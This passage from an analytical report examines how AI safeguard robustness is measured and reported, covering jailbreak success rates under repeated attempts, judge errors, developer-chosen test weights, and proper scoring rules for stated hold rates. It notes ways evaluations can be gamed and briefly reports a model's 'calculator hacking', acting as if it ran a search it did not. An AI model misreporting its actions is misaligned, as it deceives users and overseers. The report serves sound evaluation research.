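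*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by giving each harmful request its own probability of success. The method tries each request a few times, uses the results to fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between zero and one) to those probabilities, and calculates the success rate for a larger number of attempts.

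How failures are spread across requests can matter as much as the average failure rate. Suppose a safeguard always fails on one request in five and never fails on the rest. Its hold rate is 0.80 after one attempt and after ten. If every request instead has the same one-in-five chance of getting through on each attempt, the hold rate falls to 0.11 after ten attempts. A reader who sees only the single-attempt result can't tell the two safeguards apart, but the developer can if it has kept its test records.

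### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. They liken breaking the first requirement to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

Their own experiment shows how much of an apparent difference can come from repetition alone. They put 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old Meta model, 50 times each without a jailbreak. With the model set to give highly random answers, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported 31% for a single plain attempt and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't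 strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the repeated attempts.

Someone also has to choose the *judge*, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the true attack success rate is *a*, the expected measured rate is *a* times the share of real successes that the judge catches, plus (1 − *a*) times the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system. A developer that tried several judges and kept the one that gave the lowest rate could lower its reported rate by several points while truthfully reporting the judge's accuracy.

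The choice of requests also affects how safe a system looks. One of the 160 requests was for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can give without doing harm. Requests like that make a system look less safe than it is. A developer could instead make its model look safer by filling the test with crude requests that the model reliably refuses.

Published results already differ in these ways. VentureBeat compared how four companies reported hijacking tests in documents published by late May 2026. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing) and showed how the attacks' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against known attacks in one setting, its connectors to outside services, and gave a single score. Google had published no such test for Gemini 3, and Meta's figures came from 97 tasks in a public benchmark.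 A buyer could not have ranked the four companies from these documents. Anthropic disclosed the most and so gave critics the most unfavorable numbers to quote.

Results can vary by type of attack even within one company's tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded about 0.05% of the time when it tried to override the model's instructions directly, and that hijacking attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. OpenAI published both figures. A developer that published only the first would have reported a hold rate of 0.9995, while the rate for hijacking attacks was 0.962.

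If the developer publishes the result for each domain, a reader can undo a flattering choice of weights by averaging the results again with different weights. A flattering choice of test conditions is much harder to undo. Nobody can work out a ten-attempt rate for a varied set of attacks from the single-attempt average, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct such problems afterwards unless someone logged the test in fine detail. An evaluator should therefore be more reluctant to let the developer choose the conditions than the weights.

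### Where the developer puts its effort

So far, the developer has changed only how its safeguards appear. A developer that knows where the evaluator will look can also choose which safeguards to improve. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this choice.

In the paper's model, an auditor studies several kinds of harm using statistics with random noise added to protect the people in the data. The auditor has limited capacity for follow-up investigations and limited precision to divide among the statistics. Together these give each harm an *observability score* *s* between zero and one. The auditor announces its plan, and the developer then decides how much effort *m* to spend on reducing each harm. In the worked example, *m* reduces a harm of size *h* to *h* × e^(−*m*) and costs *m*²/2. The developer minimises the total observed harm,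 which is *s* × *h* × e^(−*m*) summed over the harms, plus the total cost of its effort. For each harm, it stops when a little more effort would cost as much as it saves, which happens when *m* = *s* × *h* × e^(−*m*).

The example has three harms, each of size 1, but the first matters three times as much to society as either of the others. The auditor might treat all three the same or focus on the first.

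| | Even attention | Attention concentrated on the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of follow-up | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Developer's effort | 0.177, 0.177, 0.177 | 0.375, 0.049, 0.049 |
| Harm that remains | 0.838, 0.838, 0.838 | 0.687, 0.952, 0.952 |
| Total, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |

The developer more than doubles its effort on the closely watched harm and cuts its effort on the other two by almost three quarters. The unweighted sum of the three harms rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59, but the sum weighted by importance falls by about 5% because the auditor drew the developer's effort to the most important harm.

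Burnat and Davidson conclude that the effect on welfare depends on the case. They prove that the developer's response makes matters worse in a simple setting with two equally large harms, if the developer spends its whole budget and the harm that is harder for the audit to observe is important enough. They also show that auditing in proportion to the size of each harm isn't always best. In their simulations, an auditor that anticipated the developer's response did 13–20% better than one that allocated attention by importance alone, on a measure that gives more weight to harms that are harder to observe. These results come from equations and simulated developers, so it is still an open question whether real companies move their engineers around in response to an announced audit plan, though it would be surprising if none did.

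The auditor sets the observability scores in this model, and the developer controls only its own effort. Burnat and Davidson state that their results don't cover a developer that can tamper with the audit. If the developer also decides where the auditor looks, the benefit in the table is no longer reliable, because the developer has reason to direct attention to where it has least to hide, not to the harm that matters most.

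The same formulas give a rough estimate of how the choice of weights affects repairs, if we take the break rates in the three-domain example (0.05, 0.20 and 0.50) as the sizes of the three harms and keep the precision that the auditor used under even attention. If the auditor divides its follow-up evenly, the developer finds it worthwhile to cut the hijacking break rate from 0.50 to about 0.45. If the developer chooses, it sends all the follow-up to biology, where there is little to find. It then cuts the biology break rate from 0.05 to 0.049 and does nothing about hijacking. Letting the developer choose the weights therefore inflates its score and can also remove its reason to repair its weakest safeguard.

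### Evidence from exams with a choice of questions

All of this assumes the developer knows where it is strong. Many exams give candidates a similar choice by letting them pick which questions to answer. Researchers have studied this for decades and found that candidates often pick badly.

Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, asked more than 200 students to choose among multiple-choice questions and then had them answer every question. Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, describe the results for one pair of questions. One question was much harder than the other, yet 20% of the students preferred it, and those students did far better on the question they had rejected. The students who chose the easier question did better on both questions than those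 who chose the harder one.

Essay choices turn out somewhat better. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Choice Among Essay Topics*, found that history students scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the topic they preferred, but 32% of the students in US history and 29% in European history scored higher on the other topic. Scores on the preferred essay also correlated slightly better with a separate measure of history knowledge (0.40 against 0.34 in US history), which favours allowing a choice. But Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992), in *Giving a Choice of Topics on a Test of Basic Writing Skills*, found little if any relation between undergraduates' topic preferences and their essay scores.

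People may choose poorly partly because familiar questions feel easy. Wang (1999), in *Understanding Psychological Processes That Underlie Test Takers' Choices of Constructed Response Items*, found this among 618 students who took a short chemistry exam. The students chose the questions that seemed easier, whether or not they were. A developer could make the same mistake about a domain in which it has run the same attacks for years.

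A self-selected test can therefore understate ability as well as overstate it. If the developer in the three-domain example wrongly believed that agent hijacking was its strongest domain and gave it all the weight, it would score 0.50, well below its true average of 0.75. But errors at the rate seen in the history exams would not eliminate the advantage of choosing. A developer that picked biology 70% of the time and each of the other domains 15% of the time would still average 0.86. Companies also have an advantage over students, since they can try every question in private before they choose.

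Some people are also better at choosing than others. In *An investigation of the comparability of scores between optional questions*, He and Black analysed results from English school exams in 2018 and 2019. In history, similar candidates' average marks on the easiest and hardest options differed by as much as 35% of the marks available. More able students and those from less deprived backgrounds tended to end up with the easier options, though not in every case. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, relied on this study in *Optionality*, a December 2020 briefing on proposals to give students more choice after the disruption of the pandemic. Ofqual warned that more choice could harm the students it was supposed to help. Similarly, an AI company with a large internal red team would gain more from choosing its own weights than a small company with equally good safeguards, because it would know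 better where to put the weight.

Examiners have looked for ways to correct the scores afterwards, but to adjust for the difference between two questions, they need to know how candidates would have done on the one they skipped. Thissen and colleagues concluded that a test with choice can be fair only when the choice is unnecessary. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, called choice "anathema to standardized testing" unless the options differ only in ways irrelevant to what the test measures. Bramley and Crisp (2019), in *Spoilt for choice?*, accept that choice may motivate students and give them a sense of control, but still advise against it without a very good reason. To correct a developer's biology-only score, an evaluator would likewise have to run trials on cyber misuse and agent hijacking, and could then calculate the equally weighted average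 itself.

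## Can a scoring rule make a developer's stated confidence honest?

An evaluator can encourage a developer to state its confidence honestly by paying it according to a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected payment for reporting the probability the developer actually believes. This makes a stated probability easier to keep honest than weights or test conditions, which a developer usually gains by distorting if it gets to choose them. The method suits safeguards that fail fairly often, and is weaker when failures are rare, when the developer dislikes risk, or when the developer can influence the test.

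### How the payment works

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's payment based on the probability they stated and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if stating their true belief maximizes the forecaster's expected payment, and strictly proper if only the true belief does so.

The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which Brier proposed in 1950. Let *x* be the hold rate that the developer states, and let *y* be 1 if the safeguard holds in a trial and 0 if it breaks. One version of the rule gives a score of 1 − (*y* − *x*)². Suppose the true hold rate is 0.80, as for cyber misuse in the three-domain example. A developer that states 0.80 scores 0.96 when the safeguard holds and 0.36 when it breaks, for an average of 0.84. If it states 0.95, it scores 0.9975 or 0.0975, for a lower average of 0.8175.

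For a true hold rate *p*, the expected payment is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)². The developer's stated confidence *x* affects only the last term, so overstating or understating *p* lowers the expected payment by the square of the error. Here the developer exaggerates by 0.15 and loses 0.15² = 0.0225 on average.

The logarithmic rule pays log(*x*) if the safeguard holds and log(1 − *x*) if it breaks. The evaluator would add a constant, as with the logarithmic payment for weights. A developer again does best by stating its true confidence, but one that states 1.00 faces an unlimited loss if the safeguard breaks even once.

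Some rules that look fair aren't proper. For example, an evaluator might pay a developer who states confidence *x* an amount *x* when the safeguard holds and 1 − *x* when it breaks. If the safeguard's true rate of holding is 0.80, the developer would earn the most on average by claiming certainty.

| Stated hold rate (true rate 0.80) | Simple rule | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
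| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.84 | −0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.8175 | −0.64 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | unlimited loss |

These are averages, and a single trial can easily favor an overconfident developer. Under the quadratic rule, a developer that states 0.95 scores higher than an honest one whenever the safeguard holds, which happens 80% of the time. Over 100 independent trials, its total score is higher only if the safeguard holds at least 88 times, which has about a 3% chance of happening.

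### Why proper rules are convex curves

If the developer states a confidence of 0.95, its expected payment plotted against the true hold rate is a straight line, rising from 0.0975 for a safeguard that always breaks to 0.9975 for one that always holds. Each other stated confidence gives a different line. A developer that knows its true hold rate picks the line that is highest at that rate, so its maximum expected payment follows the upper edge of all the lines.

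The upper edge of a set of straight lines never bends downwards, so it is a *convex* curve. For the quadratic rule, the curve is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), and the line for each statement *x* touches it only at *p* = *x* and runs below it everywhere else. At a true rate of 0.80, the curve is at 0.84 and the line for a stated confidence of 0.95 is at 0.8175.

McCarthy connected proper rules with convex functions in 1956, and Savage developed the idea in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery proved a more general version. The connection also works in reverse, so an evaluator can get a strictly proper rule by drawing any strictly convex curve and scoring reports with its tangent lines. A small misstatement of belief lowers the developer's expected score substantially where the curve bends sharply, but hardly at all where it is nearly straight.

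### What to settle before the developer names a figure

A stated hold rate must specify its conditions, so the parties must first agree on the event, the attackers, their budget, the deadline and the judge. They should also agree on the red team's members and instructions, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that both can significantly change the result. If any of these is undecided when the developer makes its statement, whoever decides it later can make the forecast look good or bad.

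The definition of a trial needs particular care. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each adapted to the last answer, has run one trial and not a hundred. If only the hundredth probe gets through, counting each probe as a trial gives the safeguard a 99% success rate, even though it failed in the only trial there was.

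The judge matters just as much. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were actually refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple pattern-matching judges like the one in that system catch about 90% of real successes but also count about 30% of harmless answers as successes. If such a judge scored a safeguard with a true hold rate of 0.80, it would record breaks in 42% of trials (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30).

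A developer that knew this would maximize its expected payment, at about 0.76, by stating 0.58. Stating the true rate of 0.80 would lower the expected payment to about 0.71. A proper rule gives the developer a reason to predict honestly what the judge will record, but that record reflects the truth about the safeguard only if the judge is accurate.

### A perfect score for a useless safeguard

A developer whose safeguard breaks every time gets the quadratic rule's maximum score, 1.00 per trial, by stating a hold rate of zero. In the three-domain example, an honest developer would score about 0.95 for biology, 0.84 for cyber and 0.75 for agent hijacking. The scores differ because some safeguards are more predictable than others. Results are least predictable when a safeguard holds half the time, so a developer who honestly reports that rate gets the lowest score of any honest developer.

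An evaluator therefore shouldn't rank developers by the accuracy of their forecasts. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty because some places have more predictable weather than others, so they often use *skill scores*, which measure improvement over a reference forecast such as the historical average. Gneiting and Raftery note that these scores are generally improper even when based on a proper rule. For one common version, though, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. It is simpler to publish the measured hold rate and use the forecast score only to judge the developer's statement.

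A developer can also change its safeguard to suit its forecast. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied forecasters who can influence the outcome after reporting. Suppose a developer has stated a hold rate of 0.30. Under the quadratic rule, it scores 0.51 if the safeguard holds and 0.91 if it breaks, so it now wants the safeguard to break. A developer that plans ahead can switch off its hijacking safeguard and state zero, which raises its score from 0.75 to 1.00 per trial. Repairing the safeguard completely would allow the same score, but sabotage takes much less work.

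One remedy is to add a bonus of 1 for every trial in which the safeguard holds. The rule stays proper because the bonus doesn't depend on the developer's stated confidence, so exaggerating still lowers expected earnings by the square of the exaggeration. An honest developer's expected earnings become 1 + *p*², which increases with the hold rate *p*.

| True hold rate | Honest earnings, quadratic rule | Honest earnings with the bonus |
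|---|---|---|
| 0 (switched off) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

This protection doubles the most the evaluator can owe per trial. Shi and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, a mechanism that gives none of *n* forecasters a reason to do harm costs on the order of *n* times as much as one without that protection.

The bonus also gives a developer more reason to tighten its filters for the week of the test or ban the red team's accounts. The evaluator still has to prevent changes to the version under test and check that customers get the same version.

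Sometimes the declaration itself changes the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) finds that strictly proper rules can then reward experts for manipulating events through their predictions. For example, suppose an evaluator sends its best attackers to any domain with a stated hold rate below 0.60, and they would cut the hold rate for agent hijacking from 0.50 to 0.10. Under the plain quadratic rule, the developer does best to state 0.10, attract the best attackers and score 0.91 for an accurate forecast. With the bonus, it does best to state 0.60, face ordinary attackers and score 1.24.

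The paper also constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in its model. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* instead scores several forecasters against each other, so that none gains by steering the decision. That is harder to arrange for AI safeguards, because outsiders rarely know as much as the developer. It would be easier for an evaluator to choose the red team before reading the declaration, but then it could not use the declaration to direct its testing.

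### Rare failures

Under the quadratic rule, a developer gains almost nothing by being honest about rare failures. Stating 0.999 when the truth is 0.99 loses, on average, 0.009² = 0.000081 of the full payment. If the full payment is $100,000, that is $8.10, whereas exaggerating from 0.80 to 0.95 costs $2,250. Yet a safeguard with a hold rate of 0.99 fails ten times as often as one with 0.999, which matters a great deal if attackers can try thousands of times.

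The logarithmic rule does better here because its curve bends more sharply near zero and one. Under that rule, a developer who believes 0.99 but states 0.999 has an expected loss about a tenth as large as one who believes 0.80 but states 0.95. Under the quadratic rule, the loss is less than a two-hundredth as large. However, the logarithmic rule makes the payment much more volatile. A developer who states 0.999 loses 6.9 units if a break occurs, compared with 4.6 for stating 0.99, and must be willing and able to bear such a loss.

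The evaluator also needs enough evidence to tell good safeguards from bad ones. To measure how much evidence a red-team result can provide, Kaur compares a worrying harm rate with an acceptable one half as high and calculates how far a test with no harmful answers should shift the odds between them. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is one harmful answer in a thousand, getting no harmful answers to those prompts multiplies the odds that the system has the worrying rate by 0.77. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still put 43% on the worrying one.

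The rarer the harm, the more clean trials it takes to shift the odds:

| Worrying harm rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | Clean trials to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

With a limit of 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds once the worrying rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur still sees value in testing for more common harms, because ordinary benchmarks are large enough to support a substantial claim when the harm rate is one in a hundred. The calculations assume roughly independent trials, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts, which provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

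Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur equates that drop with about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence about whether a system is safe, even if its success rate is high.

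This suggests asking the developer about whole campaigns. A claim such as "an expert team with 40 hours has a 30% chance of breaking this safeguard" falls in the middle of the probability scale, where the scoring rule penalizes exaggeration heavily and a modest number of campaigns can reveal it. Neither is true of a per-prompt figure such as 0.9999.

The developer may also be able to estimate the risk of rare failures without observing any. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method that uses each query's probability of producing the bad behaviour, rather than only whether it did. With this method, a developer might use 100 failed jailbreaks to forecast whether any of 100,000 similar ones would succeed. This could make the developer's stated figure better informed, but the evaluator would still have trouble checking it.

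*What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a large forecasting tournament on existential risks. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Similarly, a developer that always says its safeguard will hold could look competent if failures are rare.

### Developers that dislike risk

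An evaluator could make small exaggerations more expensive by raising the stakes, but this also makes the developer's income riskier. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success. With a maximum payment of 100, an honest report under the quadratic rule earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% earns 75 either way, so a sufficiently cautious analyst reports 50% instead of their real belief.

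Less cautious forecasters distort their reports less. Liu and Saona use exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion. In this model, a developer with a true hold rate of 0.80 will state about 0.72 if it values an even chance of the full payment at 38% of that payment, and about 0.60 if it values the same chance at only 14%. The risk in a $100,000 payment should matter very little to a large AI company, but it might matter to the manager who signs the declaration.

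The evaluator can correct for this if it knows how risk-averse the developer is. In the standard theory, the payments are given by the tangent lines of a convex curve. Liu and Saona convert each payment *s* into e^(−*θs*), where *θ* measures risk aversion, and show that a rule is proper for a forecaster with risk aversion *θ* exactly when the converted payments are given by the tangent lines of a positive concave curve.

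If the evaluator doesn't know *θ*, it can learn much less. Liu and Saona prove that if a rule works for every degree of risk aversion, it can reward the forecaster only for saying which outcome is more likely, though it may treat claims of certainty differently. The evaluator would learn that the developer thinks its safeguard is more likely to hold than to fail, but not whether the developer's confidence is 0.60 or 0.95.

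A lottery gets around this limit. The evaluator offers a fixed prize and uses the scoring rule to set the developer's chance of winning it. If the true hold rate is 0.80, a developer that honestly states 0.80 has an 84% chance of winning, while one that states 0.95 has an 81.75% chance. A developer that wants the prize will prefer the better chance, however much it dislikes risk. The prize doesn't have to be money. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) models it as an endorsement that helps the forecaster's reputation. A safety evaluator could not reasonably award endorsements by lottery, but it might use a lottery to decide whether to waive a testing fee.

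A scoring rule that makes honesty optimal may still pay the developer too little to justify testing its safeguard. Suppose a developer hasn't tested its safeguard and thinks the hold rate is equally likely to be 0.60 or 0.90. If it states 0.75, it can expect to earn 0.8125 of the full payment. If it first learned the true rate and stated it, it could expect 0.835. With a full payment of $100,000, the difference is $2,250, which would not buy much expert red-teaming.

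Other rules give a stronger incentive to investigate than the quadratic rule does. In an example from Liu and Saona, a risk-neutral forecaster starts at 50% and can pay for a study that will move its belief to either 75% or 25%. The study is worth 0.25 under a rule that pays 1 if the forecaster predicts the outcome correctly and 0 otherwise, but only 0.0625 under the quadratic rule. However, the first rule reveals only which side of 50% the forecaster is on, so the evaluator has to give up some precision to strengthen the incentive to investigate.

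### Evidence from classrooms, laboratories and OpenAI

Some universities have used a simple scoring rule in exams called *confidence-based marking*, in which students attach a confidence level to each answer. Under a scheme from University College London, a correct answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks depending on the level, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. The middle level gives the highest average mark to a student who is between 67% and 80% sure, and the top level does so for anyone surer than that. A student who is right 70% of the time averages 0.8 marks per question at the middle level but only 0.3 at the top. Students can learn which level to choose over hundreds of questions, whereas a developer might make only a few declarations a year.

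Hossain and Okui designed a scoring rule that should make honesty the best strategy whatever a person's attitude to risk. In their laboratory experiments, people reported better probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic rule, so the form of payment affects what people report. But their subjects were individuals, and a company's stated confidence may pass through engineers, lawyers and executives with different interests.

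The closest case from an AI developer involves ordinary conversations instead of attacks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. The team took users' conversations with an earlier model and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated grader then counted bad replies in 20 categories, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. On 6 March 2026, before the release, the team registered its forecasts, a two-week measurement period and a logarithmic scoring rule.

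The forecasts had mixed success. Across three releases, two of them analysed in hindsight, the method correctly predicted whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less frequent in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4, however, the method scored no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2.

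OpenAI improved the method after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The forecasts it had registered before the release did not significantly beat either comparison. Williams and colleagues report this, and also that correcting two of their own errors made the method look worse. Their candour is encouraging, but OpenAI made the forecasts, ran the graders and published the scores itself. The study also did not test whether payment would make a developer more honest.

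There is no known case of an AI developer or evaluator recording the developer's prediction before red-teaming and then scoring it. Collecting predictions before a safety study seems practical, though, because outside forecasters have made them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts made before the results were known for a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk. In the trial, 6.6% of participants with only internet access completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models, and the difference was not statistically significant.

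In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, proposed a way that a regulator could ask developers for such predictions. The regulator would build a new set of tests, describe them to the developer and ask for a yes-or-no prediction on each. If the developer did little better than chance, the regulator might demand more testing or block the release.

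Chan would keep the developer from running the tests before predicting their results, because the aim is to measure how well the developer understands its model. An evaluator that wants the developer's private knowledge should instead welcome earlier testing. Chan also raises the objection that a regulator could skip the predictions and run more tests. That objection is a good one when tests are easy to run, but expert red-teaming is slow. A developer with a record of accurate forecasts would give the evaluator some reason to trust its predictions about attacks that nobody has time to run.

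Chan also worries that heavier penalties for underestimating danger would push developers to exaggerate it. A proper scoring rule can reduce this problem. The evaluator can choose a convex curve that bends most sharply at the hold rates where a mistake would do the most harm, and the developer still does best by telling the truth. This assumes that the developer has no stake in the decision that follows, an assumption Boutilier relaxes.

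## What happens when stated confidence decides release, ranking or sales?

Under a proper scoring rule, a developer does best by stating its true confidence only if the score is all it gains from the statement. If its launch, sales or ranking also depends on the stated figure, it can easily gain more by exaggerating than it loses in score.

Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, modelled a situation in which a decision maker acts on an expert's probability estimate and the expert cares which action follows. In his example, a mayor plans a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to forecast rain.

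Boutilier calls the expert's benefit from the decision her *inherent utility*. The decision maker also pays her under a *compensation rule*, which can depend on her forecast, the decision and the outcome. Her *net score* is her inherent utility plus this payment, and she gives whatever forecast makes it highest on average. In an evaluation of AI safeguards, the evaluator is the decision maker, the developer is the expert, and the inherent utility is mostly the value of being allowed to launch.

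### Release at a stated hold rate of 0.90

Suppose the evaluator allows a release if the developer states a hold rate of at least 0.90, and the release is worth *V* to the developer. The evaluator also pays the developer by the quadratic rule, with a full payment of *k*, the scoring stake. A misstatement then costs the developer an average of *k* times the square of the error.

If the true rate is 0.80, as for cyber misuse in the three-domain example, a developer that states 0.90 gains *V* but loses 0.10² = 0.01 of the stake, so it will be honest only if the stake exceeds 100*V*. If the true rate is 0.89, stating 0.90 costs only 0.0001 of the stake, so the stake must exceed 10,000*V*. For a company that would lose $10 million from a refusal, the stake would have to exceed $1 billion in the first case and $100 billion in the second. With a stake of $100,000, exaggerating from 0.80 to 0.90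 would cost the company $1,000.

No stake is large enough to keep every developer honest, since one just below the threshold needs only a tiny exaggeration. But an evaluator that knows *V* can raise the threshold to allow for this. With a stake of 400*V*, a developer will exaggerate by up to 0.05 to get a release. An evaluator that wants true rates of at least 0.90 can therefore set the threshold at 0.95 and admit exactly the right developers, even though some of their statements are false. Boutilier looks for honest statements instead, because when an evaluator adjusts for lies, it and the developer must each guess what the other will do, and the evaluator usually stays unsure what the developer believes.

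He also points out that a misstatement harms the decision maker only if it changes the decision, so the penalty needs to be steep only near the threshold. A simple way to achieve this is to make any developer that states 0.90 or more accept a bet at matching odds. The developer wins 0.1*B* if the safeguard holds in a trial and loses 0.9*B* if it breaks, so its average gain is *B* × (true rate − 0.90). A developer whose true rate is 0.80 loses 0.1*B* on average, and the bet deters it from overstating if *B* exceeds 10*V*.

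| True hold rate | Quadratic stake needed | Size of bet needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100*V* | 10*V* |
| 0.85 | 400*V* | 20*V* |
| 0.89 | 10,000*V* | 100*V* |
| 0.899 | 1,000,000*V* | 1,000*V* |

The bet costs far less, though it shows only whether the developer's confidence is above or below 0.90. Developers just below the threshold will still exaggerate, but releasing a safeguard that holds 89.9% of the time does little more harm than releasing one that holds 90%.

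When *V* is much larger than the stake, a false statement may not be extravagant enough for the evaluator to recognise it as false. *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by Huang and Shoham, studies a trader who wants to push up the predicted probability of an event and doesn't care about losing money. This manipulator randomly imitates traders who have received one of the most favourable pieces of evidence. A dishonest developer would likewise benefit from stating what an unusually good developer would state. Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far a trader can move the price, and an evaluator could similarly limit how far a declaration moves its own estimate.

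### Paying the developer for a refusal

Boutilier proves that a compensation rule keeps the expert honest exactly when it equals a proper score minus her inherent utility from the decision. Here, the evaluator could either charge the developer *V* for a release or pay it *V* for a refusal, since both leave the same difference between the two decisions.

The company values a release at $10 million, and has a true hold rate of 0.80 and a scoring stake of $100,000. If it honestly states 0.80, it expects a score payment of $84,000 and receives $10 million for the refusal. If it states 0.90, it expects a score payment of $83,000 and a release worth $10 million. Because the $10 million is the same either way, the $1,000 difference in score payments now favours honesty.

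The fee works only if testing is compulsory, because a company that can launch without the evaluator's approval would rather do so than pay $10 million for permission. The US executive order of June 2026 made testing voluntary. The payment for refusals meets Boutilier's condition for *strong participation*, which is that an honest expert does at least as well by taking part as she would by staying out and getting the decision she likes best. But a public body would then be paying $10 million to every company whose model it judged unsafe.

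Full compensation would also remove much of the reason to build better safeguards, because the company would get $10 million in value whether its safeguards held 95% of the time or 50%. It might also submit weak models to collect the payment. The evaluator could add a bonus for each trial in which the safeguard holds, but it would have to be large enough to cover the cost of repairs.

The evaluator probably doesn't know *V* either. Boutilier shows that if the evaluator knows each of an expert's values to within a range of width *δ*, the expert can gain at most 2*δ* by misreporting. The limit falls to *δ* if the evaluator picks its estimates consistently, for example by always taking the middle of the range. If the evaluator pays the developer $8 million for a refusal that costs $10 million, the developer still has a $2 million motive to misreport, and the quadratic stake needed at a true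 rate of 0.80 falls from $1 billion to $200 million. If the evaluator pays $12 million, the developer prefers a refusal, and a developer with a true rate of 0.92 may state slightly less than 0.90 to get one.

Asking the developer what a release is worth wouldn't help much, because it would be paid more for giving a higher answer. Boutilier mentions that his early results with Tuomas Sandholm suggest a decision maker who always takes the best action generally can't get honest answers about both the forecast and the expert's interests. He advises consulting experts whose interests match the decision maker's or are small by comparison, or experts who have no choice about answering. A developer waiting to release a valuable model fits only the last description, and only if the law compels it to answer.

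A cheaper measure is to keep the threshold secret. Suppose the developer thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.80 and 1.00. Each 0.01 it adds to its stated confidence then raises the chance of release by five percentage points. With a stake of 100*V*, a developer whose true rate is 0.80 will exaggerate by 0.025, whereas it might exaggerate by 0.10 if it knew the threshold was 0.90. However, a developer whose true rate is 0.95 will also exaggerate, which it had no reason to do when it knew the threshold was 0.90. Boutilier finds that secrecy reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't eliminate it.

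### Sales that rise with the stated rate

Customers can have the same effect as a secret threshold if each small increase in the stated hold rate attracts a few more of them. Let the developer's profit from sales be *a* times the stated rate *x*, and the true rate be *p*. The developer then chooses *x* to maximize *ax* − *k*(*x* − *p*)², where the second term is the penalty for misstating the rate. A small increase in *x* raises profit at the rate *a* and the penalty at the rate 2*k*(*x* − *p*). These rates are equal at *x* = *p* + *a*/(2*k*), which is the developer's best statement.

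With a stake of $1 million and *a* = $200,000, the developer adds 0.10 to every rate. It states 0.60 for agent hijacking and 0.90 for cyber misuse. For biology the formula gives 1.05, so the developer states the maximum, 1.00. Any developer with a true rate above 0.90 would also state 1.00.

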